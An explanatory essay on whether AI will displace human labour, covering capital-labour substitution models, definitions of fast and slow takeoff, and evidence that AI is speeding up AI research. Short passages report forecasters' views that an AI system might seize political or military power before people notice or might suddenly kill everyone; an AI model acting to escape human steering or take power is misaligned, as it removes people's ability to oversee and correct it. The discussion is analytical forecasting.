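# Fast and slow AI takeoff and the replacement of human labour by machines that think

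## The argument that machines will take over human work, and the ideas it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) could displace human labour if machines able to do intellectual work left most people with nothing to add to production. This worry is broader than the familiar one that a machine will replace a single trade. Power looms ruined hand weavers, but wages in the industrial countries have risen enormously since, and economists have usually expected new machinery to keep raising them. People who expect displacement accept that record, but they think pay rose because people had to direct the machines. In their view, machines that can also do the directing may raise wages for a while and then make workers unnecessary.

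Machines could take over human work without any sudden leap in AI, since firms only have to keep buying whatever does the job for less. Researchers use the word "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having a modest effect on the world to transforming it. Its speed still matters, because a takeoff of months would leave workers and governments far less time to adjust than one of decades.

### Capital, labour and what each of them earns

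Economists divide the inputs to production into labour, which is human work, and capital, which is everything else. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell gives a barber's chair and scissors as examples of capital. Factories, chips, software and robots are also capital.

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. If a fourth barber would let a shop do thirty more haircuts a week, the owner would pay that barber at most roughly the price of thirty haircuts a week. Trammell and Korinek explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) that competition pushes wages towards the value of the marginal product, because a rival firm will outbid an employer who pays less, and an employer who is paying more will let the worker go. Wages in real labour markets don't match this value so neatly, but Trammell points out that the reasoning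 holds as long as pay stays within some fraction or multiple of the marginal product.

The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work. The rest is the capital share, which has ranged between 20 and 40 per cent in the developed world.

Whether more capital helps workers depends on whether it complements their labour or substitutes for it. Trammell uses hammers as an example of a complement. A carpenter with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as hammers become plentiful, each one earns its owner less, while carpenters become more valuable because there are more hammers for them to use. A machine that could pick up a hammer and swing it unaided would be a substitute, because its owner could keep adding machines without hiring anyone, and a carpenter who asked for higher pay would be competing with the price of another machine.

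The elasticity of substitution measures the difference. Suppose wages rise by one per cent relative to the cost of machines. If firms respond by raising the ratio of machines to workers by less than one per cent, the elasticity is below one, the two inputs act as complements, and the labour share rises. If they raise it by more, the inputs act as substitutes and the labour share falls. Most of the evidence so far suggests that they are complements. Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, in which the finding that capital does not easily replace labour was very robust, at least for the United States.

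### Earlier machines and the minds that ran them

Automation moves a task from people to machines, but until recently a person has nearly always had to stay close by. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) collects figures on pin-making that go back to Adam Smith's day, when ten men dividing the work by hand made almost 5,000 pins each per day. In Karl Marx's day, one woman or girl minding four machines made almost 600,000 a day, and by 1980 one person minding 24 machines made about 6 million. Output per person had risen more than a thousandfold, but someone still had to mind the machines.

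This is because machines depend on prepared surroundings for their speed. A steam locomotive is fast because a railway company has levelled the ground and laid track, and it is useless on a hillside. Factory machinery works only while the right part arrives in the right position. Langlois describes the people around it (maintenance crews, inspectors, managers) as buffers between a fast, inflexible process and an unpredictable world. Automatic telephone switches replaced switchboard operators but created work for technicians and, later, programmers.

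Machines replaced people's backs and fingers but left the thinking to them. The economist Brad DeLong, in Equitable Growth's *Reviewing Lawrence H. Summers’s Review of Piketty III* (2014), observed that no control device other than the human brain could fit in a shoebox and run on 50 watts. Each new machine made the brain that supervised it more valuable. DeLong argued that information technology had begun to replace brains as well, in offices and on factory floors. If software watches the loom, orders the yarn and handles the customer's complaint, no part of the job is left for a person, and adding looms no longer makes human work more valuable.

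The limiting case is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Trammell and Korinek define it as AI that performs all cognitive tasks at least as well as a skilled human, which excludes physical work such as plumbing. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, uses a wider definition that suits the displacement argument better, under which AGI makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computation, plus robots where the work is physical. Full automation in this sense means that machines can do every task, though people may still be doing some of them.

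### Simon, Hanson and Christiano

Economists have known since David Ricardo in 1821 that machines which directly replace workers could drastically affect wages. The modern discussion starts with Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research. In a 1960 essay quoted by Langlois, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", Simon predicted that the technical means of "substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations" would exist in much less than twenty-five years, a date that proved far too early.

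Trammell and Korinek treat Simon's prediction as the start of the subject, but Simon did not share later writers' fear that the machines would put people out of work. He argued from comparative advantage, the principle that each task should go to whoever gives up least by doing it. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, firms will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though the computer is better at both jobs. In a 1965 book he also argued that, as long as interest rates don't change, better technology can only raise real wages. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) reconstructs this argument. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Simon (1966) called automation a "bogeyman" that distracted people from worse problems, such as poverty and the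 bomb.

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson combined the hopeful and gloomy views in one model. A computer substitutes for the person whose job it takes and complements the people in all the other jobs. While computers do few jobs, the complementary effect is stronger and wages rise, perhaps a great deal and for a long time. Once computers do most jobs, substitution can become the stronger effect, and wages might then fall below what a human needs to live on. Computers get cheaper gradually in this model, so machine intelligence has no particular arrival date.

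The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the plainest version of the argument in "Three impacts of machine intelligence" (2014). He put the chance of human-level AI in his lifetime at more than one in five and expected it to bring much faster growth, much lower wages, and a future no longer shaped by human values alone. He thought the prediction about wages was the most robust of the three. He argued that machines will eventually do everything people can do, and do it as well. Only a great deal of coordination could then stop people from using them widely, and this would be hard to defend because it would mean inventing work for its own sake and giving up what the machines could have made. People may still want some services from other people, but machines would produce most of the new goods and ideas. In the optimistic case, humans would receive that wealth mainly by owning some of the machines.

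Christiano read the history of automation as some evidence about the near term and very little about the long run. He expected pay to fall for many kinds of worker and rise for those whom machines still complemented, a group that would shrink until nobody was left in it. He wrote that these changes were unlikely to come in discrete jumps, and that wages would start falling, unequally, long before everyone became unemployable. His claim concerned only what would have happened by the time AI could do everything humans can do, and he made no prediction about what would happen soon. This restriction is fair, but it makes the claim hard to test before then, because years of rising pay would not count against it.

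### The argument in four premises

With its steps written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Machines will eventually do every job as well as a person.
2. They will cost less than the pay a human worker needs.
3. Competition will lead firms to adopt them, and a collective refusal is unlikely.
4. Demand for distinctively human work will be too small to sustain most wages.

The conclusion is that most people will stop contributing to production.

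Premise 1 is about what machines are able to do and doesn't specify when. Simon accepted it and still rejected the conclusion. A common reply to the premise is that new occupations keep appearing, as web development and data science did. Trammell and Korinek answer that people have a finite set of mental and physical capabilities, so machines that reproduced the whole set could do the new jobs too. This reasoning seems valid, but it leaves open whether machines will reproduce the whole set, including what people do with their hands and legs.

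Premise 2 compares the cost of a machine with the pay a worker *needs*, which may be far below what the worker gets now. If a machine does for $20 an hour what a person does for $30, the person can keep the job by accepting $20. But the person cannot accept less than the subsistence wage, which buys the food, shelter and energy that keep a worker alive. In Trammell and Korinek's model, a firm builds robots once the labour a robot supplies is worth more than the output the same capital would yield as ordinary equipment. Growth keeps raising wages while the price of a robot stays the same, so robots eventually become worth building. With a capital share of one third, this happens when capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot that can replace a worker. But the model only shows that machines will one day undercut a high wage. To undercut the subsistence wage, machines would have to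 become much cheaper, or their owners would have to bid up the price of the energy and land that people live on.

The third premise rests on ordinary commercial behaviour. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* explains that firms use whichever mix of people and machines they believe is cheapest, and customers drift towards firms with lower prices. Machines replaced people at multiplication long ago, and a minute of a smartphone's electricity costs about one five-thousandth of a minute's median pay. A firm that refuses on principle to automate loses business to firms that do, so a refusal would have to cover whole industries, and probably whole countries, to last. Delay is more plausible than a lasting refusal. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) separates the share of tasks that AGI could perform from the share that firms actually hand over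 after considering costs, profits and the difficulty of reorganising. Premise 1 could therefore be true for years before any firm in some industries acts on it.

Premise 4 looks the least secure. Customers could plausibly want a human being for childcare, sport and religious services, and Hanson added the status of being served by a real person. His algebra shows that if spending on exclusively human work stays at a constant share of output, however small, human wages rise in step with output per person. If workers' share of income fell from, say, 60 per cent today to 5 per cent, their wages would be the same as now in an economy twelve times richer per head, and higher in a richer one. A small share is therefore not enough to make the premise true. The share must also keep shrinking, or growth must be too low to make up for the smaller share.

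### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Discussions of the end of work tend to run together a falling labour share, falling wages, unemployment, and people no longer being needed for production. A small model that Trammell uses shows how far these can come apart. Output is the square of (√machines + √workers), so machines can produce everything alone but still make workers a little more useful. With the number of workers fixed at one, his formula gives these results:

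| Machines | Output | Wage | Labour share | Output lost if people stop working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 100 | 121 | 11 | 9% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 10,201 | 101 | 1% | 2% |

Wages rise fiftyfold even as the labour share collapses, because the average wage is output per worker multiplied by the labour share, and output per worker grows faster than the share shrinks. Something similar has happened on a modest scale in the United States. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16 per cent of real wage growth there between 1954 and 2019. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers the labour share once the elasticity of substitution passes one, but lowers the wage only once it passes a higher value.

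The claim that wages will fall therefore needs a separate argument, which Christiano's essay does not quite provide. Many people reason that nobody will hire them at a decent wage if a robot can do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Trammell answers that a kilowatt-hour that can do a day's skilled work is very valuable, and that its price will reflect this. Whether wages fall depends on further conditions, such as whether robots crowd people out of scarce natural resources.

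Unemployment means that people who want work at the going wage cannot find it, which is different from a fall in wages. In principle, pay could halve while everybody had a job. Trammell and Korinek mostly assume there is no unemployment, but warn that this assumption might fail if wages dropped a long way. People might also choose to work fewer hours, as they do in Hanson's model once wages are negligible.

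The argument's conclusion describes the fourth outcome, which the last column of the table measures. In the bottom row, pay is higher than ever, but output would hardly change if everyone stopped working. Restrepo reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In his model, AI takes over all the work that growth depends on, people may keep some of the rest, and their wages settle at the cost of the compute that could reproduce what they do. Their jobs may be steady, but growth now comes from adding compute, and as Fortune (2026) noted in its report on the paper, keeping a job in this way does not give people a share in that growth.

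## What fast and slow takeoff mean, and why the speed matters for workers

The four premises don't include a timescale. If they are all true, most people lose their place in production whether the change takes eighteen months or eighty years, but the difference matters greatly to someone who is forty when it starts. The words "fast" and "slow" are imprecise because writers measure the duration of different things. A "slow takeoff" can mean anything from a few years to several centuries.

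### Four ways to time a takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from human-level intelligence to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in almost every field. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, his book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a slow takeoff as taking decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives the equation behind these speeds: the rate at which a system improves equals the effort put into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. If AI begins to supply that effort, and the work does not get harder as quickly as the effort grows, each improvement speeds up the next.

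Bostrom measures takeoff from the point when AI reaches human level, which is rather late for a study of work, since AI may replace a great many people before then. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested a different endpoint, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work, which is close to displacement itself. They call a takeoff fast if it lasts months, weeks or days, and slow if it lasts years or decades.

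In 2018 Christiano proposed measuring takeoff speed by world economic output instead of intelligence. On his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the two intervals could overlap, any growing economy would pass the test. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. At 3 per cent growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 per cent. Even a "slow" takeoff therefore involves growth about six times the 3 per cent rate, followed by faster growth.

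History mostly fits the slow pattern. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. The only apparent cases were between 4000 and 3000 BC and, on very sparse records, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Even the industrial revolution was slow by this standard.

Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, timed what AI is able to do. His clock starts when AI could readily perform 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and stops when it could perform all of them. These are the probabilities he gave in 2023, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100:

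| Takeoff lasts less than | Whole economy | AI research only | Whole economy, if AGI needs far less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | not given | not given |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

He called these numbers "not robust", as the last column shows. Changing only his guess about how much computation it would take to train AGI with 2020 methods raises the chance of a takeoff within a year from 25 to 40 per cent.

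Davidson's estimates depend on how much more effective compute AGI needs and how fast effective compute grows, where "effective" means that better algorithms count as extra computation. His best guess was that AGI needs about 10,000 times as much as AI that can do a fifth of the tasks. He expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year during takeoff, and perhaps a hundredfold. A ten-thousandfold increase takes a little under six years at the slower rate and two years at the faster one, so takeoff can be short without a sudden jump.

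The gap is the most uncertain number. Davidson pointed out that human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, which suggests that a small increase in scale could take AI from doing some jobs to doing all of them. But he also noted that people may have automated more than 80 per cent of the cognitive tasks of 1700, most of them in farming, with methods that brought them nowhere near automating the rest. AI might similarly use its good memory and constant attention to do a fifth of today's tasks, then struggle with the rest.

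Ajeya Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence in 2026, measures takeoff speed by progress in physical technology. She takes the average pace of the last twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft, and supposes that in 2028 AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields. Takeoff speed is then the number of years of progress, at the old pace, that these fields make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes, and then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI cannot speed itself up so dramatically until machines also do the physical work of making chips and everything else AI runs on, so the change is visible earlier and takes years. Many sceptics think automated science would only make research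 modestly faster or keep it from slowing down.

Cotra thinks this explains why people who agree that AGI is close disagree so much about the danger. Some expect AGI to transform the physical world almost at once, and others expect it to sustain 2 per cent growth for a bit longer. This disagreement also matters for workers, because software alone cannot replace a bricklayer.

### Why a slow takeoff brings economic change earlier

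As Christiano used the term, a slow takeoff brings more change before superintelligence arrives than a fast one does, though the name suggests otherwise. Suppose superintelligence will arrive in 2040. In a fast takeoff, the economy of 2039 looks much like today's, whereas in a slow one, weaker AI has already doubled world output by then and affected a large part of the workforce.

His reason was that developers try to make AI useful, so before they have an extremely useful system they should have a slightly less useful one, which would already be worth a lot. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed this in a published 2021 exchange with Christiano. He argued that a system with 95 per cent of the technology may have far less than 10 per cent of the effect. He gave the example of chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's machinery but have made no progress towards reaching the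 Moon. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will be selecting AI for it.

Yudkowsky also disliked the claim that slow takeoff means change comes "sooner". He said it comes sooner relative to superintelligence, but people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence to come later, so the economic upheaval they predict may also be further from the present. He was right, and the 2040 example works only because it holds the final date fixed.

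Events have favoured Christiano's view that imperfect AI can be worth paying for. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) estimated that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. Customers were buying systems well short of AGI. But revenue growth this fast also makes a fast takeoff more likely by Christiano's own test.

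### The trouble with measuring takeoff by output

Suppose that AI output is a perfect substitute for human output, so the two add together, and that AI output triples every year while human output stays at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 | |
| 2 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 3 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 4 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

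*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that technical progress could be gradual and still look like an explosion in the figures for gross domestic product (GDP). Even if AI grew at a constant rate, it would be too small to show up in GDP for the first few years.

Christiano replied there with the arithmetic behind the table. Total output first doubles within a single year between years 5 and 6. Over the preceding four years, AI alone almost doubles it, and ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. AI output tripling each year is therefore roughly the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI was producing only an eighth as much as people. Total output would have risen by little more than a quarter over the preceding four years, even with human output growing at 3 per cent a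 year. By Christiano's definition that is a fast takeoff, even though AI output grew at a constant rate.

The eightfold growth that Todd reports is on the fast side of this boundary, but it would have to continue until AI output rivalled that of the human workforce. Christiano expected growth to slow as investment became harder to scale up. He also expected AI and people to be worth more together than apart, which would raise total output earlier than in the table, though another commenter thought this effect was small enough to ignore. Christiano had put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30 per cent in 2018. In this reply he raised it to between 40 and 50 per cent, with most of that probability on cases close to the boundary. Small differences in growth rates therefore decide whether many plausible futures count as fast or slow, so the definition is a poor guide to how different they would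 be to live through.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and corresponding author of the AI Impacts study, has a more basic objection to measuring takeoff by economic output. He thinks the moment that matters is when people lose the ability to steer what AI does, and that this could easily come before growth picks up. An AI system, or a small group using one, might win political or military power without first making the economy more productive. Much of the European conquest of the Americas, for example, came before world growth had noticeably accelerated. Governments might also hoard their best systems. Christiano defended output as a reasonable measure, even if it is not what people care about, because anything able to multiply it would also have other large effects, including military ones.

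Output is relevant to workers because wages come out of it, but it can miss displacement. A firm that replaces a $30-an-hour employee with a $29-an-hour machine adds almost nothing to GDP, yet the employee still loses the job. A million such replacements would look like stagnation in the output figures. And if AI made half of everything people buy ten thousand times cheaper while the other half cost the same, a fixed basket of goods would cost about half as much as before. It would cost only slightly more if the first half had become just ten times cheaper.

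### Slow adoption and the third premise

Davidson distinguished the takeoff of AI's capabilities from the takeoff of its impact. He thought AI might go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years. He thought its actual use would take about ten years to grow from 20 per cent of tasks to more than 95 per cent, provided the AI did what people wanted. Use would lag because new technologies usually take decades to affect growth, workers and organisations under threat will try to block them, and people will be wary of handing over decisions.

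In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the second kind of delay much further. They argue that better methods affect the economy only once somebody turns them into products and those products spread through industry, and that each stage has its own speed limit. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* lists their stages, which together take decades, as invention (a new way to train a model), innovation (a product built on it), adoption (people and firms deciding to use the product) and diffusion (changes to organisations, laws and habits that make the product worthwhile).

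Narayanan illustrates the gap with early figures showing that about 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. He compares this to the electrification of factories. Owners gained little from replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor, and saved much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. He adds that slow adoption holds back invention, because AI has already learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing real work, as self-driving cars did over decades.

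If this is right, the delay that premise 3 allows for could be long. A machine that is cheaper per task does not save a company money until the company has rewritten its procedures, settled who is liable for errors and won over its regulators. These obstacles do not protect jobs for ever, since new firms can organise themselves around AI from the start and take the older firms' customers.

How long the protection lasts may depend on how fast AI improves. Firms reorganise to combine people with machines that can do part of a job. Davidson observes that if AI goes from doing part of a job to doing all of it in a few years, firms will have no time to reorganise around the partial version and may go almost directly to AI that does the whole job. A system that can read a firm's existing manuals, use its software and answer its phones requires less reorganisation than an electric motor did. Narayanan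 and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. This seems correct for safety trials, licensing and the time it takes to build a power station, but less convincing for office procedures, which a sufficiently capable system could learn or redesign.

The name "normal technology" also implies more than the evidence for slow adoption shows. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, accepts that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but objects that this doesn't mean AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies. Electricity spread slowly too, but it never became able to run the factory, as AI might.

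### Automating AI research before everything else

The obstacles that slow adoption in a hospital or a bank hardly apply inside an AI company. The developers use the technology themselves, they need few permissions, and much of their work is writing code and running experiments whose results a computer can score. Davidson therefore expected AI to automate AI research well before it automated the general economy. The field is also small. Christiano pointed out that if half of all AI labour went back into AI research, progress would speed up once AI could do the work of millions of people, long before it could do the work of billions.

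Partial automation speeds up research by only a limited amount. If AI did a fifth of the researchers' tasks instantly, they could do the rest 1.25 times as fast. Davidson guessed similar speed-ups, of about 1.3 times with a fifth of the tasks automated and about 1.8 times with two fifths. The gains grow as more tasks are automated, and in his simulations this feedback shortened the whole takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

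As of late 2026, there is direct evidence that the process has begun. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. It concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the measured rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

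Eighty per cent of a doubling is a speed-up of about 1.8 times, the figure Davidson attached to automating two fifths of AI research. The comparison is rough, because benchmark scores are not the same as research progress and AI was already helping in METR's baseline period. But it suggests that AI research is much more automated than the economy at large, where most work is still done without AI.

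The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. AI's help explains only part of the recent speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and have improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR also thought that causes other than AI's help had influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

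What happens next depends on the parts of research that people still do. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's staff described "signs of life". METR also found that progress was not being held back by a shortage of computing power or data, which counts against Narayanan's claim that AI must now wait for wider adoption before it can learn more. But these results concern tasks with clear answers. A company could double its pace on those and still be slow to produce a machine that can run a restaurant or manage a hospital ward.

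If research runs far ahead, the economic data will give little warning. Davidson noted that a company may use its best model to build a better one instead of selling it. The company would start selling in earnest once further improvement became harder, and by then its best model might be able to do almost any office job.

### What the speed changes for workers

At Narayanan and Kapoor's pace, ordinary turnover could absorb much of the change. If a career lasts forty years, about 2.5 per cent of workers retire each year, and a firm that automates no faster than this can shrink its staff without dismissing anyone. Young people would lose the most, because they would find fewer openings, but they would at least know this before choosing what to study.

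Davidson's ten-year rollout is already too quick for that. Going from 20 to 95 per cent of tasks in ten years means automating 7.5 percentage points a year, three times the rate of retirement. People would have to change occupations in mid-career, and some would retrain for work that AI took over before they had finished. Yet this is a *slow* takeoff by most of the definitions above, and it leaves time to respond. In the early years many workers would complement the new machines and might earn more than before, giving them a chance to save and buy capital. Governments could see which occupations were losing pay and change taxes and benefits while most voters still had jobs.

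Governments might not use the extra time a slow takeoff would give them. Yudkowsky doubted that early signs of powerful AI would provoke a sensible reaction. He gave the example of Covid, when rich countries that had vaccinated most of their own people did not rush to build more vaccine factories. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that human institutions work on much longer timescales than a rapid acceleration would allow. A legislature that needs three years to pass a pension reform would have time for perhaps three attempts in a ten-year takeoff, but could not complete one in an eighteen-month takeoff.

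In a fast takeoff, displacement would come almost everywhere at once. A bookkeeper who loses a job to software today can look for one in sales, but that won't help if the same system learns both jobs in the same year. Workers would also have had no long period of rising pay in which to acquire a stake in the machines. Restrepo models gradual and abrupt transitions separately and shows that wages could follow quite different courses in the two. Manual workers might have longer because someone must first build the robots, unless AI improves physical technology as quickly as in Cotra's fast scenario.

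In the fastest scenarios, firms have no time to replace their staff with machines. Yudkowsky told Christiano that he expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, in which case wages would never fall to the cost of a machine. The displacement argument applies only if takeoff is slow enough for firms to replace workers, and by Christiano's measure a few years could be enough.

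## When machines raise wages and when they lower them

While firms are replacing workers, the pay of those who remain can rise or fall, depending on how many machines there are and what they can do. A warehouse that buys another ordinary forklift needs another driver, but if it buys a self-driving one, it may need one driver fewer.

### More machines, with the same technology

The table below shows how the wage changes as capital (K) rises from 1 to 9, while labour (L) stays at 1 and technology stays the same. The wage is the marginal product of labour. Each row uses a different elasticity of substitution and a different formula, so only the changes within a row are meaningful.

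| Elasticity | Formula for output | Output | Wage | Total income of capital owners | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | KL/(K + L) | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.25 → 0.81 | 0.25 → 0.09 | 50% → 90% |
| 1 | √(KL) | 1 → 3 | 0.5 → 1.5 | 0.5 → 1.5 | 50% → 50% |
| 2 | (√K + √L)² | 4 → 16 | 2 → 4 | 2 → 12 | 50% → 25% |
| Perfect substitutes | K + L | 2 → 10 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 9 | 50% → 10% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the wage more than triples, and the owners of nine machines together earn less than the owner of one did. Trammell compares these owners to people who own the oases in a desert. If they all dig new ones, the price of water falls faster than the quantity rises, and everyone who drinks the water benefits.

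The row for an elasticity of 2 repeats Trammell's small model, in which pay rises while the labour share shrinks. If machines and the worker are perfect substitutes, each adds one unit of output however many machines there are, so the worker's pay stays at 1. Trammell and Korinek show that this case is the exception, because more capital raises wages at any finite elasticity if capital and labour are the only two inputs.

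Wages do not fall in any row of the table. More capital can lower them only if some other input is scarce. If people and machines were perfect substitutes but both needed land, whose owners received a tenth of output, the same increase in capital from 1 to 9 would cut the wage by about 15 per cent. When production needs other inputs like this, even an imperfect substitute can lower wages if it is close enough. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, this happens once the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour exceeds about three, which is higher than existing estimates.

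### Machines that take over new tasks

The self-driving forklift changes the technology as well as the number of machines. Economists usually study such changes with a task model, in which output comes from many tasks and automation moves some of them from people to machines. Trammell and Korinek trace the approach to a 1998 paper by Joseph Zeira. In a simple version, machines do a fraction *b* of the tasks, people do the rest, and output is

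Y = (K/b)^b × (L/(1 − b))^(1 − b).

Each automated task gets K/b units of capital, and each remaining task gets L/(1 − b) units of labour. One unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one unit of labour would. In the results below, capital is fixed at 10 and labour at 1.

| Tasks automated | Capital per automated task | Labour per remaining task | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
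| None | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 33.3 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 60% | 16.7 | 2.5 | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 5.0 | 10.4 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 11.1 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 1.1 |

As machines take over more tasks, output keeps rising, but the wage peaks at about 3.2 when they do 54 per cent of the tasks and then falls almost to its starting level. Automation raises pay by raising productivity, because capital is more plentiful than labour and so more gets done on a newly automated task. But it also lowers pay by displacing workers, who crowd into the remaining tasks and make each other's work less valuable.

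The gain from automating another task shrinks as the crowding gets worse. When machines do 30 per cent of the tasks, each automated task has 23 times as much capital as each remaining task has labour, so automating one more brings a large gain. At 90 per cent, each automated task has only 11 per cent more capital than each remaining task has labour, and the gain is almost nothing. When machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks (about 91 per cent), the two amounts are equal and the wage is 1, the same as a unit of capital earns. Further automation changes neither output nor pay, because firms no longer care whether they use a person or a machine for the next task.

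The early part of this process looks much like ordinary economic progress. Following earlier work by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, Trammell and Korinek point out that when tasks complement one another, automating some of them has the same effect on output as an invention that makes workers more productive, because people can concentrate on the tasks machines cannot yet do. This holds only while capital is more plentiful per task than labour. So two centuries of rising pay are consistent with a model in which pay later falls.

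Whether automation hurts workers also depends on how much capital the economy has built by the time it happens. If there were 100 units of capital instead of 10, the wage with 90 per cent of tasks automated would be 8.7 instead of 1.1.

### Hanson's model of falling computer prices

Hanson described the same rise and fall in 2001, but attributed it to the falling price of computers. In his model, people are better than computers at every job, by a margin that differs from job to job. Firms give computers the jobs where this margin is smallest, and move on to others as computers get cheaper. At any time, a person and a computer are equally good value in one job, the border job. The human wage therefore equals the cost of a computer's work multiplied by the human advantage in that job.

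Cheaper computers pull this wage down, but they also push it up by moving the border between computer and human jobs to work where people have a larger advantage. In Hanson's numerical example, the human advantage is three times as large three quarters of the way along the range of jobs as it is one quarter of the way along. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, computers can go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three quarters in four years. Over that time, the price of computers falls to a quarter of its starting level and the human advantage at the border triples, so by Hanson's formula the wage falls by 25 per cent, even though output per person more than doubles.

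After that, wages depend on how large the human advantage over machines is in the hardest jobs. If that advantage has a ceiling, wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices. If it keeps growing quickly enough as machines take over harder jobs, wages can keep rising.

Under assumptions Hanson considered conservative, the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year before machines can replace people generally and by 45 per cent a year afterwards, which cuts its doubling time from 16 years to 18 months. Wages fall despite this growth because the number of machine workers grows faster than output.

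How far wages fall depends on the model's assumptions. In Trammell and Korinek's simplified version, capital can serve as either ordinary equipment or robots, and both need a fixed amount of land. If technical progress improves both the equipment and the robots, the wage falls towards zero. If it improves only the equipment, the wage levels off. Hanson also assumed that doubling every input would yield much less than double the output, and he acknowledged that growth theory often favours more generous assumptions. These choices affect whether pay falls below subsistence, but not whether workers are displaced from most jobs.

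### Korinek and Suh's race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the compute a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet takes very little, while walking over rough ground takes a lot, although people find it easy. In their model, the limit of what machines can do rises each year, and machines do every task below it as well as people do. Korinek and Suh assume that tasks complement one another more strongly than in the example above.

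This assumption makes the fall in wages later and steeper. One example again has 10 units of capital and 1 of labour, but the elasticity between tasks is only 0.2. The wage climbs to nearly seven times its initial level by the time machines do about 82 per cent of the tasks. It then drops by about 85 per cent by the time they do 91 per cent. The fall ends at the same point as before, because that point depends only on the ratio of capital to labour. Workers in such an economy would earn more than ever just before the collapse, so they could not predict it from the trend in wages.

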